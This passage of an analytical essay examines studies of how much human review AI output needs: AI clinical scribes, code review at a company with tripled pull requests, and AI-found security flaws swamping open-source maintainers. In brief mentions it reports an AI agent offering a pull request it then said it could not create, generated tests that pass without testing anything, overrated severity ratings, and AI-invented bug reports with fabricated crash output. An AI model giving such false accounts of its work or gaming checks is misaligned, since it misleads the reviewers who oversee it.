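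The trial tested the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up from late 2025, developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time per typical issue with AI, and 25% less in total. Only nine had returned, and METR warned about selection effects. Participants in such an experiment must be willing to do some of their work without AI, so if those who gain most from AI decline to take part, or withhold the tasks where it helps most, the trial underestimates the time saved. The effect therefore appears to have reversed within a year, but neither trial gives a reliable estimate of its size.

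### Emergency notes: time calculated from reading speed

A clinical note is much shorter than a GDPval task, and the doctor who checks it usually took part in the consultation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of AI documentation tools and found that few measured how much editing the drafts need. In simulated consultations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

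Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, examined real notes. Over four weeks in 2025, 20 doctors at a Melbourne hospital used an AI scribe for 248 patients. A typical draft was 168 words long. The doctors added a median of 50 words to each and usually deleted nothing. The researchers compared drafts with final notes but did not time anyone. They calculated the time from word counts instead:

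| Step | Assumption | Hours for 248 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Typing every note by hand | 54,140 words at 52 words a minute | 17.4 |
| AI writes the drafts | 10 seconds each | 0.7 |
| Doctor reads the drafts | 44,589 words at 238 words a minute | 3.1 |
| Doctor adds and deletes text | 20,414 words at 52 words a minute | 6.5 |

The last three rows come to 10.3 hours, so the AI saves 7.1 hours, or 41%. For fast typists the saving is 35%.

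The calculation assumes that a doctor reviews each draft by reading it once at an average adult's speed, which takes 45 seconds. It allows no time for looking at the transcript or recalling the consultation. The calculated saving is 1.7 minutes per note, so a doctor who spends that much longer on checking saves no time. If these doctors had needed the 4.5 minutes per draft that clinicians took in simulation, they would have taken longer than the 4.2 minutes calculated for typing a whole note. The two figures come from different software and different patients, so this comparison only shows how easily the result could change.

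The calculation also leaves out the time some doctors spent dictating all or part of the note to the software. It ignores the time doctors spend thinking when they type a note from scratch, too, which makes the AI look worse. But Akhlaghi and colleagues acknowledge that AI notes may be longer than the ones doctors would have written, in which case 17.4 hours is too high a starting point.

The published word counts don't quite add up either. The drafts plus the doctors' additions, minus their deletions, come to 60,455 words, about 6,300 more than the reported total for the final notes. The authors' affiliations also include the company that supplied the scribe. The study provides good evidence of how much text doctors changed, but its evidence on time saved is weak.

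### What clinicians change

Most of the Melbourne edits restored information that the scribe had left out of its draft. The doctors made 872 additions and 271 deletions, and about 83% of the additions contained information already in the transcript. Doctors revised the history of the patient's current problem most often, followed by the plan for managing it.

Omissions are harder to spot than mistakes, which affects review time. A wrong word is on the page, but a doctor notices a missing symptom only if she remembers it or goes back to the source. O'Kane and colleagues report that in studies of AI drafts, about 3.5% of the sentences in a transcript were wrongly missing from the note, while about 1.5% of the sentences in the note were invented. Evaluators judged 44% of the invented sentences serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions.

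Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined the edits that 73 clinicians at a Californian medical centre made to 200 AI-drafted notes. They divided the edits into 713 passages and sorted them by content. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 12% changed terminology and 7% changed style, such as by making the wording more cautious.

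Many of these edits are tiny. In one of their examples, a clinician changes "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to "500 mg". In another, "cramping" becomes "cramping at night". Each takes a few seconds to type, but a word count doesn't measure the harder work of noticing that the dose was nonsense and knowing the right one.

The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how many drafts they signed unchanged. An unchanged draft may have been perfect, or the clinician may not have read it. Guo and colleagues did not measure time.

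Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, reviewed 32 studies and found that edits to AI-generated drafts averaged about 45 words, similar to the edits in Melbourne. They conclude that these tools move effort from writing to verification. The tools reduce typing, but that alone doesn't establish that they save time overall.

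### Controlled trials of AI documentation

In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) studied 17 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. Each doctor prepared a discharge summary and then a referral letter for six simulated patients, while software recorded how long each document took. The researchers randomly assigned eight doctors to edit AI drafts and nine to write the documents themselves. Both groups had templates and could copy text from the patient's record.

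Without AI, a discharge summary took roughly seven and a half minutes, and AI saved 59 seconds. A referral took just under three minutes, and AI added 53 seconds. The net saving was about six seconds per patient. Neither effect was statistically significant in the trial, so AI may make no difference to how long either document takes. Both effects became significant when Takayama and colleagues ignored the fact that each doctor had written several documents. That analysis makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because it treats 102 summaries as if 102 different doctors had written them.

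The order of the work may explain the contrast. By the time the doctors came to the referral, they had already read the record and written a summary. Doctors without AI could put what they knew into a short letter, while those with AI had to check a new draft. The trial wasn't designed to test this explanation.

Specialists rated the documents without knowing which group each came from. On most measures, they preferred the documents that doctors had written with AI to those that doctors had written alone. Unedited AI drafts took the least time but got the lowest ratings. The doctors' checking therefore improved the drafts a good deal, and the hospital got better documents at about the same speed. The evidence is limited because a single specialist rated all the documents for each patient, two of the raters had written the simulated records, and the university department had helped develop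 the software.

A larger study, in Freiburg, tested a different kind of assistance, software that suggested how a sentence might continue as a doctor typed the conclusion of a discharge letter. The doctor could accept the suggestion or keep typing. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) followed 27 junior eye doctors for a year as they wrote 15,615 letters. The 11 doctors who chose to use the software sped up from 39.5 to 46.7 words a minute, while the 16 who did not sped up from 41.8 to 44.4.

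Users saved about 23 seconds per 100 words and non-users about 8, so the AI accounts for perhaps 15 seconds of the saving. This may overstate the AI's effect, because doctors chose their own group. Thirteen of the 16 non-users had tried the software and given it up, so the users were the people it suited. Heilmeyer and colleagues report that the difference in improvement is statistically significant, but give its p-value as 0.045 in one place and 0.004 in another.

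They also measured time only from opening the text editor to the last keystroke, so if a doctor reread the letter after she finished typing, that checking did not count. Words per minute can also overstate the time saved, because a doctor who accepts a long suggestion with one keystroke gets a higher speed even if she would have been content with a shorter sentence.

A senior doctor had to approve every letter and could send it back for revision. The average number of review rounds per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among AI users and from 1.27 to 1.23 among non-users. The AI users had more room to improve because they started with more rounds, and the study could not confirm any difference between the groups. AI did not visibly increase the number of rounds, but there is no firm evidence that it reduced them. The study did not measure how long each round took, so supervisors could have spent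 longer on AI-assisted letters.

O'Kane and colleagues describe a randomised trial that compared two commercial AI scribes with usual care. Changes in the time spent on notes were modest, and only one scribe did better than usual care. Studies that compared the same clinicians before and after they got a scribe generally found that it saved time, but most had no control group. Several of these studies also found that notes became longer, which takes up more of the next reader's time.

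Clinicians often still like these tools. In the largest survey in the review, the share who met the criteria for burnout fell from 51% to 29%. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing one, even if it takes as long. That would benefit clinicians, but it would not give hospitals time to see more patients.

### When the draft leaves out the reason

An average of 45 or 50 words per draft describes the ordinary case. Occasionally, a draft records a decision but not the reason for it. For example, a discharge summary might state that doctors stopped a drug but not that the patient had reacted badly to it. The person finalising the summary then has to search the record or find the colleague who made the decision, even though the correction may be only six words long.

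Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, found accounts of such work in an analysis of 64 public Reddit discussions among nurses, doctors and other health workers. Four of the discussions provided most of the material on AI documentation. Contributors said they drafted faster but still had to check sources and make corrections. Fewer described reconstructing clinical reasoning that the draft had left out. Nobody measured how long this took. People who post about a tool may not be typical of those who use it, so the accounts show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

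Even a few notes that take a long time to correct could affect the average. If one note in 50 took an hour to correct, that would add 1.2 minutes per note, which is most of the 1.7-minute saving that Akhlaghi and colleagues calculated. A study of a few hundred notes would include only a handful of such cases, and they would appear as minor edits in a study that counts words.

The authors' main concern is that the person responsible for the check may be unable to do it. They use the discharge of newborn babies as an example. Information about whether a baby is ready to go home is spread across the written record, nurses' bedside observations and conversations with the parents. If AI summarised the record, a doctor could check the summary against it and still miss anything that was never written down. This concern is hypothetical, since the study did not observe any hospital using AI for this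 purpose.

### Why the results differ

AI drafts can save more time on longer documents. That fits the Kyoto trial, where AI seemed to help with the summary and hinder the short referral. Length should matter even more for replies to patients' messages. Suppose a doctor would write a 30-word answer, but the AI drafts a friendlier one of 120 words. At the speeds Akhlaghi and colleagues assumed, typing her own answer would take about 35 seconds and just reading the draft would take 30. She would have about five seconds to check and change the draft before it took longer than typing. But longer work isn't always better suited to AI. In GDPval, drafts failed more often as tasks got longer, and the time spent reviewing a failed draft is wasted.

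Checking also takes longer when the reviewer doesn't already know the source material. Someone who does a task by hand learns the material along the way, but a reviewer has to read it separately. GDPval's graders were new to each task and had to read through its files, which helps explain the 109 minutes. A doctor who has just seen a patient already knows much of what the note should contain. That advantage shrinks if she checks the note at the end of the day, and a colleague who was not in the room doesn't have it.

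How much time an AI draft saves also depends on what it is compared with. Akhlaghi and colleagues compared it with a hypothetical doctor who types every word. The doctors in Kyoto had templates and could copy and paste, and as Heilmeyer and colleagues point out, many hospitals already work that way. An AI tool may save little time compared with a good template, even if it is much faster than typing from scratch. Some controlled experiments found that earlier speech recognition slowed documentation by 16% to 18% compared with typing.

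People using AI can save time by checking less, which only an audit of the finished work can reveal. Lijo cites an experiment in which management consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% of them were right. In another study, physicians using AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored higher for their reasoning. Measuring only time would have missed the lower accuracy in the first study and the better reasoning in the second.

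For the consultants, Lijo calculates a break-even defect cost of about 47 minutes, only nine more than the entire task took without AI.

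## What happens to code review when AI multiplies the code?

Software companies' systems record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when it took effect. These data can show what happens to reviewers when hundreds of colleagues speed up at once. The trials of AI drafts can't show this because they timed individuals, one document or task at a time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3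 in April 2026.

### How much of the increase came from AI?

He and colleagues compare each developer's output before and after she starts using AI, then adjust for how her coworkers' output changed over the same months. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would mislead, because early adopters were already much more productive before they adopted. Suppose a developer starts using AI in March and then opens 30% more pull requests than before, while coworkers whose AI use stayed the same open 10% more. The estimated effect of AI is 1.30 ÷ 1.10, a gain of about 18%. Economists call this method "staggered" difference-in-differences because developers started in different months, which lets the researchers repeat the comparison many times. In the main sample, 451 developers used AI at some point and 113 never did.

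The method assumes that, without AI, the adopters' output would have changed as their colleagues' did. Adopters' output was not trending upward in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. But AI use was not randomly assigned, and some developers may have started using it in the same month they decided to work harder.

In the researchers' preferred model, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 46% above its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. AI probably raised output, but by an uncertain amount. Reviewers had to deal with the extra changes whether or not AI caused them.

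### Three times the changes, one and a half times the reviewers

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times. Output per developer doubled, so the number of active developers must have grown by about half. The number of reviewers also grew by about half, so there were roughly as many reviewers per author as before. Each reviewer's load doubled because each author produced twice as much.

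Hiring doesn't solve this problem when colleagues review each other's work, since a new engineer also writes changes that somebody has to review. In Naito's equation, incoming work and review capacity are separate quantities, which suits a patent office better than a software team.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because volume tripled, these percentages alone don't show the large changes in the number of pull requests in each group. The table gives those numbers for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, assuming the published shares and the growth in volume cover the same period.

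| What a human reviewer did | Before | April 2026 | Change per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.1× |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 | 1.9× |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 | – |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 2.1× |

The number of changes that reviewers commented on grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Silent approvals per reviewer nearly doubled, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Similarly, in monthly figures from He and colleagues, the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

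This fits Naito's theory, which predicts that when work outgrows capacity and the institution avoids a growing queue, the amount of careful review stays about the same and the remaining work gets less scrutiny. But the records don't show how long a reviewer looked at a change, so when she approves it without comment, she may have read it closely and found nothing to say, or she may have just clicked a button. Counting pull requests also understates the extra reading, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

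The company used AI reviewers to make up for the fall in human review, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Late in the period, it also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human coverage was a deliberate choice. The difference-in-differences method applies to developers' output, not to the company-wide fall in coverage. The only evidence on coverage is one company's trend over time, so the effect of code volume can't be separated from the effect of automatic approval.

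### Longer waits are not longer reviews

He and colleagues also compared pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 announcement, AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for their first human review and took about 20% longer to get from that review to the final decision, usually a merge.

Neither figure measures how long reviewers spend reviewing. Suppose a reviewer reads a change for ten minutes at 4 p.m. on Monday and asks a question. The author replies at 11 the next morning, and the reviewer spends two minutes on the answer and merges the change. The recorded interval is 19 hours, but the review took 12 minutes. If the author had replied shortly before 3 p.m., the interval would have been 20% longer with no extra work for the reviewer.

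The delay could come from authors with too many open changes, reviewers with too many in their queues, or more careful reading. He and colleagues think reviewers were probably more engaged. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments but needed no more rounds of review, which suggests that reviewers discussed them more without asking for extra rework. That is plausible, but the changes the company labelled may also have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. By April 2026 about 90% of pull requests carried the label, which left few without it for comparison.

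Across the company, the time within which nine out of ten merged changes were finished rose to a peak of about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026 because fewer changes went through the slow kind of review, in which a reviewer comments. For changes that did receive comments, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. A manager who saw only the overall figure could mistakenly conclude that reviewers had caught up.

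### Why open-source reviewers exchanged more comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that AI code needs no more rounds than human code. The study analysed 278,790 conversations, each a thread of comments about particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. People reviewed code from AI agents in 6,519 of these threads and code from humans in 116,874. The threads about AI code had 11.8% more rounds.

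The two studies use the word "round" differently. For He and colleagues, more rounds would mean that the author had to revise and resubmit the change more often. Zhong and colleagues count each comment in the thread as a round, including the AI agent's replies. Threads about human code averaged 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase is about one extra comment in every five threads. The 11.8% increase is close to the 9% increase in comments that He and colleagues found, although they counted human comments for a whole pull request.

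Some of the extra comments may come from agents often replying to review comments, when a human author can fix the problem without replying. The reviewer then has to check whether the agent's reply is true. In one 16-comment exchange, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create one.

The studies also define AI code differently. Zhong and colleagues count code as AI-generated only if an AI account submitted it. Code that a developer wrote with AI but submitted under her own name counts as human-written, which may blur the comparison. In He and colleagues' study, an employee was accountable for the changes labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues also adjusted for author, month and size, while the 11.8% is a simple difference between averages, so it may partly reflect which projects used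 agents and what they used them for.

The comments differed more in content than in number. Reviewers opened 31% of threads on people's code with a question aimed at understanding the change, but only 17% of threads on agents' code. They more often just told the agent what to do. This might save time, but it may also mean that reviewers no longer expect an author who can explain the reasons for a change.

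Human review coverage rose in open source while it fell at He and colleagues' company, so AI coding does not always reduce coverage. Using public GitHub data, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of agent-written pull requests merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the steady rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. Such rates also depend on who is contributing. The developer who started the agent was often the only person to examine its work, and agent-written code can look either more or less reviewed than human-written code depending on whether that counts as independent review.

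### What merge and revert rates can't show

If thinner review let more bad code through, developers might have to undo, or revert, more changes. He and colleagues found that reverts instead made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. The merge rate slipped from 91% to 85%, but that drop is too small to suggest a large increase in unusable code.

The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality now that reviewers check less thoroughly, because a merge shows only that a reviewer approved the change. If reviewers approved everything unread, the merge rate would be close to 100%.

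Reverts are better evidence because they happen after acceptance. But a defect leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo that change instead of patching it. A crash on the login page meets all three conditions within an hour. A security hole that nobody has exploited goes unnoticed, as does code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. Developers may patch a small error in a large change, because undoing the whole change would also remove useful work.

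The number of faults can rise even when their share holds steady. Reverts per developer rose by about 40% at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, but they became a smaller share of output because total output per developer rose by about 80%. AI-written changes were also six to seven percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this figure describes who writes the reverts, not how often developers later undo AI-written code.

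He and colleagues also looked at what authors did after an AI-written change. Within a week, the same author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) than after other changes from the same month. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so the extra fixes may simply reflect a busy author. The test misses repairs by colleagues, repairs in other repositories and faults that take months to appear. It could also miss a general decline caused by thinner review, because AI-written and other changes were about equally likely to get human review. Such a decline could affect both and leave the difference between them unchanged.

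Bug fixes grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times their earlier level per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of this may come from how AI tools word the titles that He and colleagues used to sort changes. The researchers can't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The evidence weighs against a sudden collapse in quality, but the miss rate remains unknown without an audit of merged changes, including those that nobody reviewed.

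### What reviewers say has become harder

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads, and 2,590 usable survey responses received in July and August 2026. The paper does not name the developers' company, but it is presumably Microsoft, where three of the four authors work and the fourth was an intern.

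Among respondents who had worked professionally before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become more difficult since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. The survey also asked about specific problems:

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
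| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than she wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| A poor explanation took extra time to understand | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
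| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The author's revision did not address comments | 14% | 24% | 31% |

Reviewers say that change descriptions lack context less often than before, but that they more often spend extra time on badly explained changes. The interviews suggest this is because AI writes a description for almost any change but may explain only what the code does, not why anyone wanted it. The reviewer then has to work out the purpose, which the author may not know either. In the survey, 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

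Some 56% also feel more mentally drained by review than before, compared with 24% who don't, and 53% report less patience and focus. One interviewee said of hurried authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". He and colleagues' intervals and comment counts would not measure this mental strain.

The 2,590 usable responses came from only 9% of the 28,130 people Newman and colleagues emailed, and only 6% of those emailed finished the survey. To keep it short, they gave each person only some of the questions, so the comparisons with the time before AI rest on about 240 to 320 people per question. Overloaded reviewers may have been too busy to answer, or especially keen to complain, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

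The answers also depend on memory, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI had affected their own speed. The interview and survey results sometimes conflict. Interviewees complained of code authors who ignored their comments, but survey respondents said this now happens less often. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees, who do a lot of reviewing, see more of the worst cases.

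Still, the survey is useful because it fits the records from the other company. He and colleagues could see that silent approvals had doubled per reviewer, but not how carefully the reviewers had read the code. At Newman and colleagues' company, 35% of reviewers say they review less thoroughly than they want to at least half the time. The two groups work at different companies, but the survey answers make it harder to believe that most silent approvals follow a careful reading.

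### Who bears the cost

A well-prepared pull request explains its purpose, stays small, includes evidence that it works and comes from someone who will answer questions and maintain the code. Preparing one takes the author time. With AI, she can skip much of this work and still submit something that looks finished, so the reviewer has to do it instead. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing work "reviewability debt".

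In a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. Many said they now do extra work, such as running the code themselves and inspecting the tests, because generated tests can pass without testing anything important.

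The respondents also said how likely they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated tests passed. For simple cleanup, 86% were likely to accept a human's change and 74% an AI's. For refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, the figures were 52% and 20%. This was the largest gap, perhaps because passing tests can't prove that the code still behaves the same way. For code that controls logins or security, few were likely to accept either (8% and 5%).

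These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and its wording drew attention to the lack of a human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits.

Reviewers can also postpone AI-written changes or skip them. About 65% of respondents said they were more likely to do so when the description was vague and generic, and 51% when the change altered the software's behaviour without tests. About 13% review AI-written changes last. Postponing saves the reviewer time but adds to the backlog, and a careful author who used AI may wait because of other people's careless submissions. This may be one reason AI-written changes waited longer for a first review at He and colleagues' company, though that study did not record why reviewers delayed.

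Some respondents said they treated AI-written changes much like other changes when a trusted person took responsibility for them. The burden of review therefore depends partly on incentives. Under a target based on merged pull requests, like the one He and colleagues studied, the author gets credit for each change but the reviewer gets none for checking it. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned a similar pressure to merge three pull requests a week.

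All of this is self-reported. In the records He and colleagues studied, employees approved about half of all changes without a comment and merged many more with no human review. That is hard to reconcile with the high standards that Rahman and colleagues' respondents describe. Many of those changes may have been routine, and employees may trust each other more than open-source maintainers trust strangers. Reviewers may also lower their standards when the queue is long.

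### What carries over to safety-critical software

None of these studies focuses on software for aircraft, medical devices or other equipment that can injure people when it fails, but reviewers' time is limited there too. Newman and colleagues' median respondent spends between 6 and 10 hours a week on review. If she spends 8 and her load doubles, she needs 16 to keep reading as carefully. Lines changed per developer grew by a factor of 2.4 at He and colleagues' company, so if her reading time is proportional to changed lines, the same increase would take her to about 19 hours.

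Code volume may grow less in safety-critical systems. AI increased output by about 44% in that company's newer repositories but by only 12% in those created before 2022, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Safety-critical systems often stay in service for decades, so they may resemble the older code more. Few of their makers are likely to offer unlimited AI use and set a public target for doubling output.

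The company could also let a third of its changes through without human review, which some organisations would not allow. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and Debian, which makes a version of Linux, that require human review of every pull request. Under such a rule, coverage stays at 100% however many changes arrive. More changes would instead lead to a longer queue or to silent approvals in place of careful reviews, and a regulator who looked only at coverage would miss the silent approvals.

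Reviewers who are short of time might still read the most dangerous code carefully and approve routine changes with little scrutiny. Rahman and colleagues' results on security-sensitive code suggest that they would want to. But He and colleagues' coverage figures are averages over all changes, so they can't show whether reviewers actually do this.

The reassuring revert rates apply least to safety-critical software. If a change breaks a customer-support website, customers complain and an engineer can undo it the same day, but the maker of an infusion pump can't easily undo a faulty update after the pump has given a patient the wrong dose. Some of the worst faults also appear only when rare conditions coincide, so a revert rate measured over a few months could look excellent even if thousands of devices in use already had such a fault.

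## What happens when AI finds security flaws faster than people can confirm and fix them?

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, can't ignore reports of security flaws as easily as a company can cut back on reviewing its own code. If they ignore a true report, an attacker may find the same flaw and use it to read private data or take over a computer. AI models now find such flaws, known as vulnerabilities, far faster than before, and many are in software that a few people maintain, often as volunteers.

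### From candidate to installed fix

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes counts for most stages of this work. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the company describes scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. It was then withholding that model from the public because others could misuse its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. A finding passes through these steps:

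| Step | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | The AI model | Describing a possible flaw and estimating its severity |
| Reproduction | Usually one of six outside security firms | Making the fault happen |
| Severity rating | The security firm, later the maintainers | Judging how much harm an attacker could do |
| Disclosure | The security firm or Anthropic | Looking for an existing fix, then reporting the flaw privately |
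| Patch | The maintainers | Designing, testing and releasing a fix |
| Installation | Everyone who runs the software or builds it into a product | Updating to the fixed version |

Severity is hard to judge from code alone. Mythos rated a flaw in a program called Temporal Server as critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3 on a ten-point scale because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

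Anthropic sends some findings directly to maintainers instead of through the security firms, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The maintainers then have to work out for themselves whether the flaws are real.

Work can therefore pile up in two places. The confirmation backlog contains possible flaws that nobody has checked yet, some of them false, while the repair backlog contains confirmed flaws with no released patch. Any competent security firm can help confirm flaws, but patching them usually requires someone who knows the code well and has the authority to change it.

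### Anthropic's counts in May and November 2026

The May counts below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, and the November counts come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Both sets cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
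| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the patched share doubled. Over those 23 weeks, total reports grew by about 149 a week and known patches by about 23. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers would have needed nearly four years at that pace to patch the rest.

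The confirmation backlog also grew. Each week, security firms reviewed about 190 candidates, while Claude produced almost 640 new ones. By November the firms had reviewed 17% of all candidates, up from 8% in May, but the number of unreviewed candidates had grown by half. Of those, 3,225 had gone directly to maintainers, up from 1,129 in May.

Confirmed flaws also pile up before anybody tells the maintainers. By November, the firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 may never need a report, because somebody had already reported the flaw or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because of limited capacity. Since maintainers can't patch flaws they haven't heard of, these waiting flaws are also part of the repair backlog, although the table leaves them out.

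Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports by May but only 71% by November, and the number of unanswered reports rose from 145 to 1,452. This is probably because maintainers can't keep up. Several had told Anthropic by May that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. Recent reports have had less time to get an answer, but that is a less likely reason for the drop because nearly all the reports in May were recent too.

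Organisations that own the code can fix flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

### Unreported fixes, embargoes and duplicates

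The true number of patches is probably higher than the 629 Anthropic knows about, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, a notice that tells users about the flaw. Anthropic then has to find the fix by scanning the code with Claude.

Some flaws may also lack a patch because the report is new. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, for about 45 days after the patch. This gives users time to update before attackers can read how the flaw works. In May, Anthropic said it was still early in the 90-day period and expected many more patches soon.

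By 2 November, however, every report sent by 22 May was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from those first 1,596 reports, 967 of the reports would still have no known patch. Those missing patches can't be explained by the reports being too recent, though unreported fixes probably account for some of them.

Duplicates may also explain some of it. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company discovered in the autumn that many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. It stopped counting these and some findings it had withdrawn, which made three of the November totals lower than October's. If the May total still contained duplicates, the number of distinct flaws reported has grown by more than the table shows. Maintainers had presumably already spent time on some of the duplicates.

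### How accurate are the candidates?

By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 of them (90.6%) valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. About three in ten of the findings checked were therefore real but less serious than their original rating.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates that Mythos had rated high or critical, and predicted nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That prediction is reliable only if the reviewed findings were typical. Echo, a software supply chain company that compiled the May figures, warns that the firms probably did not receive a random selection. If only 40% of the 4,450 unreviewed candidates were serious, the total would be about 2,900. Anthropic has not published accuracy figures for the unreviewed candidates.

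A "valid" finding isn't always useful. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody had already reported the flaw, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. The 94.2% valid rate on its November dashboard includes both kinds. Anthropic says the number of patches measures impact more reliably, though more slowly.

Among the small group of flaws that had reached the public record, Mythos's most serious ratings were the least reliable. Help Net Security examined 27 flaws with CVE numbers, which identify entries in the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after maintainers and independent scorers assessed it. Fourteen of the 27 ratings differed from the later ones, and 13 of those 14 were too high. A security team that worked through the findings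 in Mythos's order would have spent its first hours on some flaws that were less serious than their ratings.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells access to Claude and security tools built on it, and finding many valid flaws helps it sell both. Anthropic may be right that human capacity is the limit, but that explanation also draws attention away from findings that were false, overrated or trivial. Outside firms did most of the reviews, although Anthropic engaged them, and maintainers decide for themselves what to patch.

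Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Anyone can later check the published details against the fingerprint to see whether the company changed them. The fingerprints don't show how many of the unchecked candidates are real.

### How curl's reports changed

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. His posts and talks give a maintainer's view of the same problem.

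In an angry statement in May 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg announced that curl would ban anyone who submitted a report invented by AI. He said the project had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk on 6 October, Stenberg (2026) examined one of the invented reports. It blamed a function that did not exist and described a crash that never happened, with made-up debugging output as proof.

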